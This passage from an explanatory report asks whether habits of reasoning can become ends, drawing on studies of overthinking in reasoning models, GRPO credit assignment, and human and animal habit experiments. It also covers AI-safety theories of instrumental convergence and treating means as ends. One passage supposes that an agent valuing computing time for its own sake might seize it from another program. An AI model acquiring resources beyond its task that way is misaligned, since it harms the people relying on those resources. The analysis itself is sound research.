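The conclusion does hold for a reasoner that cannot tell whether it has succeeded. If K is 1 and p is one half, its probability of success is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after ten, but never reaches 1. Every further attempt helps a little, and the reward includes no penalty for making one. If each attempt subtracted 0.01 from the reward, the reasoner would do best to stop after six, because the seventh would raise its probability of success by only 0.008.

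A weaker result holds for a reasoner that can tell when it has succeeded. It earns the same reward whether it stops immediately or idles for another hundred steps, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages idle steps. Language models probably fall between reasoners that can tell and reasoners that can't, since they recognise a correct answer only some of the time. Further checking can increase a model's reward when it is unsure, and doesn't reduce the reward when it is sure.

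Zhai and colleagues extend their argument to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. The smaller model can learn long-winded reasoning from the larger one without ever being rewarded for a correct answer. This is a problem for step 5 of the regress argument, which assumes that an agent stored its rules because they had benefited that agent.

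### How much of the reasoning does a model need?

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of models' reasoning was unnecessary. They cut off each passage of reasoning after its first step, then after its second, and so on, making the model answer immediately each time. If the full passage has N steps and the model first answers correctly after k of them, the passage's redundancy is 1 − k/N. For example, a passage of 20 steps that could have ended after four is 80 percent redundant.

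They tested four models on 60 grade-school problems and 150 competition problems, with three attempts at each, and measured redundancy in the 1,880 attempts that ended in a correct answer. Average redundancy was between 61 and 93 percent for every combination of model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, at least half the passages needed only their opening step. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was not trained to reason at length, giving the answers from the same shortened passages. On the competition problems, the average percentages were as follows:

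| Model | Redundancy when the model itself answers | Redundancy when GPT-4o mini answers | Easiest problems (model itself) | Hardest problems (model itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0 | 60.2 | 94.7 | 84.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 52.0 | 73.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.9 | 31.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 |

One problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although the first step established that x could be anything except 0, which makes the answer 0. In the rest, it repeatedly derived the same result and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. But in another problem, which involved converting a number between bases, it needed all 45 of its steps.

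These percentages do not show that a model could have stopped sooner. A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been worth doing if there was no way to tell beforehand that the answer was right. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns whether the model still needed a step to reach the answer, not whether writing the step was pointless. The measure also treats the steps after a lucky early guess as unnecessary.

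Redundant reasoning is much harder to recognise while the model is still working than afterwards. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning whenever two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the number of words by 68 percent, but accuracy on the competition problems fell from 72.5 to 32.5 percent. The model often restated an intermediate result before finishing the calculation, which triggered the rule too early.

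Other researchers have found substantial redundancy with different measures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote between 41 and 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares accuracy at many points in each passage of reasoning, using 16 trial answers per point. In six open models, between 41 and 74 percent of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points below the peak. The peak of a noisy series tends to be partly luck, so this comparison probably exaggerates the harm. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on mathematics problems, which had the most redundant reasoning, and by 17 points on difficult science questions.

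### Credit for checking after the answer

A reward that ignores length explains why useless reasoning can survive training, but not why it would increase. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, assigns credit. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four attempts are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others get −1. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt.

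Suppose a correct attempt has 20 sentences of reasoning, and the answer first appears in the eighth. The twelve sentences after it get the same +1 reward as the eight that produced it. Wei and colleagues argue that if successful attempts tend to contain more checking than failed ones, training can reinforce the checking along with the solution.

They looked for this pattern while training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. As the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose, it used more words associated with checking, both before and after the answer appeared. It also repeated its answer more often in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same problem.

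This correlation is not enough to explain the increase. Suppose that after finding the right answer, the model checks it 80 percent of the time, and checking never changes the result. In 100 correct attempts, the model checks in 80 and stops in 20, and every attempt gets +1. In the basic form of the update, a rarer choice gets a larger push each time it occurs, so each attempt without a check has four times the effect of each attempt with one. The 20 attempts without a check therefore cancel out the 80 with one, and on average the model checks as often as before. In a small group of attempts they may not cancel, so the rate of checking can drift up or down by chance.

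A steady increase needs some further cause. One possibility is that checking is useful because it sometimes corrects a mistake. Another possibility is that the network learns to check before the answer appears and carries the habit over to afterwards. Checking beforehand can lead to a correct solution, so training would tend to reinforce it. If the network does not clearly distinguish the two situations, it will also check more where checking no longer helps. This explanation would fit the increase that Wei and colleagues observed both before and after the answer appeared, though their experiment did not test it. The stored rule would then resemble "check your work", without the condition that makes checking worthwhile.

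Other results suggest the pattern is not universal. *APR* (2026) finds about as much redundancy in incorrect attempts (42.5 percent) as in correct ones (39.8 percent), so extra reasoning does not always accompany success. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), models rarely continued for long after reaching the correct answer, although they spent a substantial part of their reasoning on checking.

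Wei and colleagues' own main experiments also produced no general increase in reasoning length. They applied ordinary GRPO to three Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The models' reasoning fell to between 91 and 98 percent of its original length. When the researchers changed the training to favour versions of the successful attempts that ended soon after the answer, reasoning fell to between 72 and 78 percent of its original length, while average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. This suggests that the credit given to later sentences affects how long a model reasons.

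The largest model in these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and dates from January 2025. Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose training may penalise length in ways their developers have not described. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now let users choose how much reasoning effort a model uses. At medium effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software engineering test with 76 percent fewer output tokens. Opus 4.5 may simply be more capable, so the comparison does not show how many of Sonnet 4.5's tokens were redundant.

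Comparing one model at two effort settings shows more clearly what extra effort achieves. On a coding test by the Chinese company Z.ai, its model GLM-5.3 scored 31.4 percent with about 50,000 tokens per task at high effort, and 34.5 percent with about 75,000 at maximum effort. The additional tokens brought a modest gain. A user who chooses the effort setting makes part of the decision about how long to reason, much as the programmer did when she limited the delivery planner to five routes. Within each setting, the model still relies on what it learned in training to decide which questions need more thought.

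## Can a stored way of reasoning become an end in itself?

According to step 6 of the regress argument, something an agent stored because it was useful can become an end in itself, as money did for the miser. Whether the same can happen to a way of reasoning depends partly on what the agent has stored.

### Procedures, values and goals

The delivery planner's practice of comparing five routes could take any of these forms:

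- A procedure is something the planner does. A loop in its code works out one route after another and ends after the fifth.
- A value attached to a procedure is a stored estimate of how good it is to carry the procedure out. The planner has a number for "compare more routes", say 6, and another for "send the van now", say 2, and it does whichever has the higher number.
- A goal is a state of affairs that the planner tries to bring about. Comparing routes might serve the goal of having accurate travel times for the whole road network.

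Suppose the programmer deletes the loop. A planner with only the procedure sends the van along the first route it finds. A planner with a stored value chooses to compare routes whenever it can, but otherwise takes its next best option. A planner with the goal looks for travel times elsewhere, perhaps by asking the drivers or requesting traffic reports.

An agent weighs its ends against other things it could have, so only the value and the goal look like ends. The agent never weighs the loop, which runs when the program reaches it. Even the value may be just an ordinary cached value, which further experience can lower.

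A procedure with no goal behind it can still do harm by running where it doesn't help. The planner's loop does this when it compares travel times after snow has left only one road open, even though nothing in the planner ranks comparing above delivering. The programmer can fix this by rewriting the loop. If comparing travel times were one of the planner's goals, the planner might find another way to get them after the rewrite.

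### Habits without stored values

Human habits can also be procedures of this kind. Dezfouli and Balleine give the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. She walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses, without making a new decision at each step. On their account, a planning process selects the whole sequence as a unit, and the individual steps have no values of their own.

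They tested this with 15 people, who each did 270 trials. On every trial, a participant pressed key A or B to bring up one of two slot machines. Each key led to its usual machine 70 percent of the time. She then pressed A or B again to play the machine. Her chance of winning was either 70 or 20 percent, and it changed from time to time.

Suppose she presses A, then B, and wins. On the next trial she presses A again but gets the other machine. If she repeated A because it has a high stored value, the win gives her no reason to press B on this machine. If she is instead repeating the whole sequence A–B, she will tend to press B anyway.

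People tended to repeat the second key only when they had won on the previous trial and had repeated the first key. This effect was 2.7 times its standard error. Winning had no detectable effect by itself, so people had not simply carried over the value of B from one machine to the other. They were also faster when they completed a winning sequence than when they broke it off. Dezfouli and Balleine compared two families of models and found a probability of 0.99 in favour of the family with sequences.

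They concluded that stored values for single actions are unnecessary to explain habits in this task, though the results do not rule them out. The whole sequence may also have a stored value. In their model, a planner evaluates the sequence, but they acknowledge that people could have learned its value by trial and error.

Morris and Cushman changed the task so that the two explanations made different predictions. In the original task, all wins looked alike, so someone running through a sequence could learn that A–B had won without noticing which machine had produced the win. She would then seem to have a stored value for A. Morris and Cushman gave each combination of machine and second key its own final screen and a score between −5 and 5 points. Someone who planned with sequences should now notice where a good score came from and choose the first key that usually leads there.

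Averaged over usual and unusual destinations, a higher payoff still made the 96 people in the analysis more likely to repeat the first key. Planning with sequences cannot explain this. But they also showed Dezfouli and Balleine's pattern of repeating whole sequences. In the fitted models, planning had an average weight of 0.44 and stored values 0.56.

A second experiment, with 197 people in the analysis, tested how people choose the sequences. Both first keys now had the same 20 percent chance of leading to a red screen, so a payoff there gave a planner no reason to prefer either key. But people repeated their first key more often after a good payoff on the red screen, as stored values predict. They had no detectable tendency to repeat the whole sequence after these trials, though they clearly tended to repeat it after ordinary trials. Morris and Cushman infer that people in this task chose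 sequences by planning, and single actions partly by stored value. The evidence on sequences is less settled, because the best-fitting model in the first experiment used stored values for sequences too.

These experiments involved key presses, so applying them to reasoning is an analogy. If the analogy holds, someone who always lists a plan's advantages before its drawbacks may have a stored value for doing so, or may just be following a sequence. In the second case she has no estimate of how good the practice is, so step 6 has little to apply to.

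The persistence of a habit is also weaker evidence for a new end than it seems. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that an animal may keep acting after the food it earns is devalued because it is confused, forgetful or unable to combine what it knows with what it wants. They also note that heavily trained rats ignore devaluation only in tests where pressing the lever delivers nothing. When pressing delivers the devalued food, these rats cut back about as quickly as lightly trained ones. This fits an outdated cached value better than a strong liking for pressing. Rats with damage to the brain network for goal-directed control keep pressing even when this delivers food they will not eat, so persistence despite such feedback can also come from a failure of control.

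### When would a rule of reasoning be an end?

A rule of reasoning would have become an end if it met three conditions:

- The agent represents following the rule, or the state it produces, as an outcome.
- That outcome can guide new plans.
- The agent pursues it at a cost to its original goal, and can foresee the cost.

The delivery planner fails the test of representation because its model predicts where the van will be and how many parcels it will have delivered, but not how many routes the planner will have compared. The planner therefore can't prefer a future in which it has compared five routes to one in which it hasn't. A planner that also modelled its own computations could have that preference, and so can a person who thinks, "At least I looked into it properly."

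The programmer could test for new plans by moving the program to a computer that ends every run after three comparisons. A planner with only the loop would compare three routes. If making five comparisons had become one of its aims, it might start a second run to complete them. A second run would not be conclusive, because Cushman and Morris found that people can select a goal by its stored value and then plan flexibly to reach it.

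The most informative condition is therefore that the planner must give something up to make the comparisons. On a snowy morning with one open road, it would have to predict that five comparisons will delay the van without changing its route, and then make them anyway. If it wrongly expected the comparisons to help, it would only be mistaken about a means. Suppose the planner maximizes D + wC, where D is the number of parcels delivered minus the penalty for time, C is the number of comparisons and w is the weight it gives to each comparison for its own sake. If w is 0, comparing is purely a means. If w is 0.4, the planner would give up as many as two parcels to make five useless comparisons. So a means can become an end by degrees, and the amount an agent will give up for it when it expects nothing in return measures how far this has gone.

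The value placed on a way of reasoning should also outlast the task. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that the brain weighs benefits and drawbacks carefully while selecting a goal but, once committed, values things mainly by whether they advance that goal. Someone who has set out to compare ten hotels may go through the whole list even after finding an ideal room at the third. While she does this, comparing hotels resembles an end. If she has no wish to compare hotels the next day, she was committed to a task, and step 6 requires something more durable.

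### How much harm could a small bonus do?

Valuing a means even slightly as an end can ruin an agent's performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in an example with three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state. From there it can move to the means, which has a reward of −1, and then to the end, which has a large reward. After reaching the end, it goes back to the common state for a long time.

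Suppose the end is worth 20 and the agent then has to wait 100 steps on average before it reaches the means again. Each cycle earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent maximizes a slightly different reward, which gives the means 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

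Marklund and colleagues' general result concerns rewards of the form

r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

where r(s) is the true reward in state s, V(s) is the value of being there, including the rewards it leads to, and β is the degree to which r̂ treats value as reward. For any fixed β above 0, the agent stays at the means if the reward at the end is large enough and the wait is long enough. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the end only rarely but can return to a valuable means often.

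Thinking fits this description well. The planner can complete only one delivery round a day, but it can compare routes every second. Suppose a round takes eight hours and delivers 100 parcels, or about 0.0035 parcels a second. If the planner gave itself a bonus worth 0.01 parcels for each one-second comparison, with no limit on their number, it would score highest by comparing routes all day and delivering nothing.

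This result shows what happens once an agent treats a means as an end, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent's own means will turn into ends. Marklund and colleagues do describe how an AI system could adopt someone else's means as its own ends. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, and an assistant that learns from her choices concludes that she likes the taste of vegetables. They prove that a common method of learning rewards can make this mistake because it attributes every choice to immediate reward, while people also consider later rewards.

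The same mistake could happen with reasoning. If people who rate a model's answers prefer those that show a lot of checking because they expect them to be right, the learned reward may favour checking even when it doesn't improve the answer. But the model would never have valued checking as a means to its own ends, so this is not the process that step 6 describes. Training on that reward might also teach the model only a procedure for checking, without giving it any desire to check.

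### Can search be pointed at any goal?

Some AI researchers expect capable agents to keep their stored rules subordinate to their goals. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) considers trained AI systems that contain a general search process, which works out how to reach whatever target it is given. If researchers could read a network's internals well enough, they could find this process and give it a target they chose. As evidence that people have such a process, he describes a colleague whose work had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague is unlikely to have had a separate stored routine for each of these tasks.

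Stored rules would then serve whatever target the search has at the time. In Wentworth's example, a program searching a maze works faster if it estimates each square's distance from the exit by measuring a straight line and ignoring the walls. This method depends on the layout of space but not on which square is the exit, so it still works if the exit moves. Wentworth also expects a search process to call itself on smaller problems, and he would change only the target of the outermost call. For the delivery planner, "compare the routes" would be one of these smaller problems, dropped when it no longer helps with deliveries.

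In the comments on Wentworth's post, one critic objected that this relies too heavily on search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten or a million, and the result would depend mostly on how it generated them. Another critic cited the chess program Stockfish, which speeds up its search with specialized estimates of whether a move is likely to win. Making it maximize its number of pawns instead would require replacing these estimates, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal. If the goal changed but the old estimates remained, they would still steer the search towards winning. An observer might mistake these outdated estimates for a goal of winning.

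Wentworth agrees that most people "mostly just operate out of cache". He assumes that there is a search process that can take a new target, but accepts that this assumption could be wrong. It seems to have been wrong for one small agent. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect a network with about 5 million parameters that had learned to play Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers searched the agent's internal activity for a representation of its current goal. They found no more information about the goal there than in what the agent could see on the screen, and steering the agent with the patterns they found did not change what it pursued.

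The researchers had more success with the agent's parameters. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the parameters that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 parameters was enough for the original to match the trained copy on the new reward. However, each goal had its own set of parameters, and the researchers found no common place to insert an arbitrary goal. They concluded that the agent had reflexes for particular goals and no long-range reasoning that they could redirect. This agent therefore had no general search that its stored rules could serve, though a much larger model might well be different.

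### Planning that runs on learned values

In a rival group of theories, planning depends on learned values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises one by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In their theory, human values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that particular contexts activate. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. If it strengthens thoughts in general, it should also strengthen thoughts about how to think. Someone who made a list and then had a good idea would become more inclined to make lists in similar situations.

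In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI and the brain, proposes a more detailed mechanism in which the brain assigns every thought a number, its valence. A thought with positive valence stays in mind, and if it is a plan, the person will probably carry it out, while a thought with negative valence is replaced by another. Valence ultimately comes from innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval, but it spreads between thoughts by learning. If one thought often leads to another, its valence moves towards that of the second, even if nothing happens outside the person's head.

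A thought such as "I'll consider some alternatives" can therefore acquire positive valence because it has often led to a welcome plan. Byrnes says this also applies to thoughts about thinking, such as a resolution to think carefully or to trust one's gut, and that once a person likes a pattern of thinking, the liking "changes the ground-rules governing future steps of deliberation". Two people with the same drives could then reach different conclusions because they came to like different ways of reasoning early on. Of these theories, Byrnes's is the closest to the regress argument's claim about reasoning rules.

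Liking a way of thinking is still not enough to make it an end. If considering alternatives stops leading to good plans, its valence should fall by the same process that raised it. But this correction may be slow. According to Byrnes, when no innate drive intervenes, the brain's guess about a thought's valence becomes its actual valence. A person who considers alternatives without acting on them, and enjoys each one, may get no signal that the practice has stopped being useful.

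Byrnes also describes how people assign valence to ideas about themselves. A smoker can want a cigarette and dislike the fact that she wants it. Similarly, someone can like the idea of being a careful thinker, which makes plans that fit this idea more appealing. Such a person represents careful thinking as an outcome and may find new ways to achieve it, so she meets two of the conditions. To meet another, she would have to keep deliberating even when she knew it was making things worse. Even then, she might be doing it for the approval of others.

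Byrnes's and Wentworth's theories are compatible up to a point. If valence selects the targets of planning, changing an idea's valence would give planning a new target. But Wentworth would then expect most of the person's habits of thought to serve the new target, and to disappear where they did not. On Byrnes's account, a liked habit keeps its valence until experience lowers it, and in the meantime it influences which plans the person considers.

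### Is there a line between means and ends?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into those that help an organism reproduce and those that evolution preserves for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change, because they came early and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would be very difficult. They could be mistaken for what evolution is "for", since they persist and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Ngo suggests that human goals develop in the same way. A person adopts strategies for her early goals, the strategies become hard to change, and she then develops further strategies to serve them. We could describe the resulting goals by which have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them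 terminal.

The planner's limit of five could become entrenched like this without any stored value. The drivers' screens might have space for only five routes, and the program for testing old deliveries might expect five results. Changing the limit to six would then break both. Rules of reasoning seem especially likely to become entrenched because so many other parts of an agent depend on them. If Ngo is right, the regress argument could replace step 6 with the claim that stored rules become harder to change as more things depend on them.

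However, that claim would support a different conclusion. A rule can be hard to replace even if the agent would gladly be rid of it, which is how many people feel about their keyboard layout. The older distinction also helps predict how people respond to news. Someone who travels by train only because it is cheap will stop when fares rise above the price of flying, while someone who loves trains may pay the difference. Many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, so strategies don't always become goals. Intermediate cases exist, and the weight w allows for them because it can be zero or any positive number.

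### Why general rules are the likeliest candidates

The rules of reasoning most likely to become ends, if any do, are those that help with almost every task, such as gathering information, keeping options open and obtaining more computing time. AI safety researchers call subgoals like these instrumentally convergent, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them. Wentworth suggests that they may be among the heuristics that depend on the environment and not on the goal, and that are therefore easy to reuse when the goal changes. If he is right, they would also survive a change of goal, which is one thing we would expect of an end.

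Having information or spare time meets the condition of representation more easily than "compare five routes" does, because it is a state that an agent can picture and plan for. An agent can also reach that state in many ways. For example, a planner that valued information could question drivers, buy maps or send a van out to explore.

General rules also get more reinforcement and fewer corrections. Suppose stopping at the depot is useless on half of all mornings, while gathering information is useless on one in a hundred. Over 300 mornings, the planner has about 150 chances to learn that the depot isn't always worth a stop, but only about three to learn the same about information. On the other 297 mornings, a planner that wants information as a means behaves just like one that wants it for its own sake, so training cannot favour either.

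One weakness of this argument is that an agent that can plan doesn't need to store a desire for information, because it can work out on each occasion that information would help. Pursuing something as a means also limits how an agent will get it. A planner that wanted computing time only to make deliveries would not take it from the program that sends drivers their addresses, because then the parcels wouldn't be delivered, but a planner that wanted computing time for its own sake might.

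The claim that general usefulness makes a rule more likely to become an end is still a conjecture. Nobody appears to have taught a person or an AI system a general rule of reasoning as a means, removed its benefit, made it clear that the benefit was gone, and then found that the learner would give something up to keep following the rule in new ways. People do seek out information they can't use, but this is weak evidence for step 6. Curiosity may be an innate drive that evolved, in which case people didn't first learn it as a means.

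## Do habits of thinking persist when thinking no longer helps?

Experimenters can apply the devaluation test to thinking as well as to lever-pressing. They would let a person learn that careful thought brings a benefit, remove the benefit, and see whether the person keeps thinking carefully. The person also has to know that the benefit is gone, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did when they returned to the lever.

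Psychologists have come close to testing this by paying people for mental effort, announcing that the pay has stopped, and then offering them a choice between easy and hard problems. The tests on language models are less clean, because the model may not be able to tell that more thinking is useless. In these tests, researchers have given models questions that have no answer, or put the correct solution into a model's reasoning while it was still working.

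### Learned industriousness

Psychologists have long held that people and animals avoid effort when they can. In Clark Hull's version of the law of least effort, an animal that has earned the same reward equally often in two ways gradually comes to choose the easier one. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, accepted the evidence for this law but pointed out that choices between equal rewards are rare in everyday life, where more work usually brings more reward. He proposed that effort produces a similar sensation in very different tasks. If rewards often follow this sensation, it becomes less unpleasant and somewhat rewarding, so someone who has earned rewards through hard work at one task will work harder at others.

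The theory covers mental effort too. Eisenberger assumed that doing a hard sum and lifting a heavy weight produce related but not identical sensations, so training with one should partly carry over to the other. He expected the training to carry over more widely in people who had earned rewards for effort at many kinds of tasks.

Much of the early evidence came from rats. In a 1967 experiment that Eisenberger describes, one group got food after every trip down a runway and another after every 15 trips. All the rats then learned to press a lever that gave food with every press. When the lever stopped giving food, the rats in the 15-trip group pressed it more than the others. In 1979 Eisenberger and three colleagues made some rats press a lever hard for food and let others press it lightly, while matching the number of presses. The rats were later fed for running back and forth in a runway.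 After that food stopped, those that had pressed hard ran at a much higher rate. In students, the difficulty of a set of anagrams affected how long they later kept trying to solve an unsolvable puzzle.

In all these experiments, the learner had to discover that effort no longer helped. A rat that has learned that food can take 15 trips has good reason to keep trying for a while, and so does a student who believes that a puzzle can be solved. The theory doesn't predict that effort becomes a new end either. Eisenberger called the sensation of effort a secondary reward, or conditioned reinforcer. A liking for effort that faded once the rewards stopped would be an outdated cached value.

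### Choosing harder sums for no pay

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, told people plainly that the pay had stopped. They recruited 121 participants at a German university for a laboratory experiment. In the training task, participants saw a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one that had come one, two or three places earlier. Each of the 15 blocks was worth between 1 and 60 cents. For 63 participants, harder blocks paid more, and within each level of difficulty the pay rose with effort, which the researchers estimated from the force of each person's heartbeat. The other 58 got random amounts from the same ranges. None of the participants knew what determined the pay.

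Everyone then did 50 addition problems, choosing among five levels of difficulty, from sums of numbers up to 3 to sums of numbers up to 35. They knew they would earn nothing more and would not find out how well they had done. Those who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, and the others chose 2.87, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but not quite significant without that adjustment (p = 0.055).

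Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online five times, with 1,457 people. They could not measure heartbeats, so pay in the experimental group depended only on the difficulty of the block. Across all five experiments, the experimental group chose problems that were 0.22 standard deviations harder (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). The difference was statistically significant in two of the five. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the experimental group would choose harder sums than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 percent of the time.

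At any given level, the two groups were equally accurate, and in the laboratory their heart measurements showed no difference in effort, so these people did not just pick hard levels and then stop trying. A wish for approval is harder to rule out. The researchers falsely told the laboratory participants that nobody could see their screens, and excluded seven people who did not believe it. Some of the others may still have chosen hard sums because they like to think of themselves as people who choose hard sums.

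The preference also lasted through the task. If it came from a cached value, every unpaid sum should have lowered it a little. But in the laboratory the gap between the groups showed no clear change over the 50 problems, and online it grew slightly, if anything. This is only weak evidence against a cached value, because the task took about 20 minutes and the estimates of change were imprecise.

Clay and colleagues concede that people may have learned to connect money with difficult tasks rather than with effort, and that this connection may have biased their choices much as a habit would. They think this is unlikely after such brief training, but Morris and colleagues' experiment with months makes it more plausible, because brief training had a lasting influence there too.

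### Did they enjoy the effort?

If effort had become an end for these people, we might expect them to want it or enjoy it more. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) tested this with 194 people in *The pleasure of effort*. The training task was similar, but the experimental group's pay now depended only on the heart measurements. Each control participant received the same amounts as someone in the experimental group, in a random order. Everyone then did 20 easy and 20 hard additions without pay, and this time they could not choose the level. They rated how much they wanted to do each set of problems and how much they had liked solving each one, while electrodes recorded the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

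The groups did not differ in the activity of either muscle before or during the sums. But in the seven seconds after a hard sum, the smiling muscle was more active in the people who had earned money for effort, by about 12 percent of its resting activity. After easy sums the difference was about 5 percent, which was not significant. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the pleasure came afterwards because the money had come after the effort.

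The ratings did not match the muscle measurements. People who had been paid for effort did not report wanting or liking the arithmetic more than the control group did. Kraus and colleagues calculated that the wanting ratings were about 600 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, and the liking ratings more than 5,000 times more likely. So the training had not made these people want effort, at least by their own account.

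Relief could explain the smiles, since a hard sum is unpleasant and it feels good when it ends. Kraus and colleagues reject this explanation because, in the experimental group, more activity in the smiling muscle went with more liking for the hard sums, and they expected relief to produce the opposite. But they found this pattern only when they compared people with one another, and found no reliable sign of it from one problem to the next within the same person. People who smile a lot may also give generous ratings. The researchers also left out 14 people, mostly because of faulty electrodes and other technical problems, and 11 of them came from the experimental group, which made the groups slightly unequal.

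### Why do the results differ?

*An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weaker effect. According to Brooker and Lo Iacono's *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* (2025), it found limited evidence that rewarding adults for effort made them more willing to choose harder tasks after the rewards ended, and mixed evidence that it did so in an unrelated task that had never been rewarded. Brooker and Lo Iacono reran the analysis and got the same results, apart from small rounding and typing errors, and changing some of the statistical assumptions made no important difference. This makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new people.

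The results may differ less than they seem to, because a small, real effect should reach significance in some experiments and not in others. If the true effect is 0.22 standard deviations, an experiment with 240 people has about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant difference, and an 80 percent chance requires about 650 people. Four of the five online experiments by Clay and colleagues had between 228 and 255 people, and one of those four found a significant difference. The fifth had 500 people and found a clear difference.

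Clay and colleagues paid their control group at random, so its members could have learned that hard blocks paid no better than easy ones, and might then have chosen easier sums. Without a third, untrained group, we cannot tell whether the group paid for effort came to value effort more or the control group came to value it less. Kraus and colleagues mention an experiment that compared pay for effort with pay for good performance and found a similar but weaker result.

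Another possible reason is that people carried only part of what they learned to a new task, as Eisenberger predicted. Remembering letters and adding numbers are both short exercises on a screen, with levels of difficulty that are easy to recognise, so a less similar task might show less transfer. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026), eight weeks of jumping exercises produced no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, or in how much physical effort they chose to make in a different task. The training lasted much longer than the 15 minutes spent remembering letters, but the researchers note that physical effort has generally shown less transfer than mental effort.

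Brief training may also draw on associations that people already have. *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026) reports that feedback during small steps of a task made effort feel more rewarding within a single session but did not change how much effort people reported making. The paper suggests that the feedback revived old memories of effort being rewarded. If Clay and colleagues' training did the same, the results would depend on what each participant had learned at school or work, and would reveal little about how a new end forms.

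### Questions that have no answer

Eisenberger's students kept working on a puzzle that had no solution, and language models can do the same. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a piece of information needed to answer a question. For example, one problem asks for the distance James runs in a week and gives the number of sprints he runs at a time and the length of each sprint, but not how many times a week he runs. They made 582 such questions from grade-school problems and 58 from competition problems. They made another 300 by attaching the wrong question to a story, and 50 by asking for the value of a formula such as ln(a + b) without giving a or b.

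A good response would point out what is missing and stop. Fan and colleagues counted the tokens in each response and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the model had declined to answer or asked for the missing information. These are some of the results for the grade-school problems:

| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, incomplete question | Identified the gap and declined (%) |
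|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when they could not succeed, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. Training a model to reason does not always make it worse at spotting the gap, since o1 declined more often than GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on the meaningless formulas and declined in only 6 percent of cases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 7,937 tokens and never declined. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may be very different for the leading models of late 2026.

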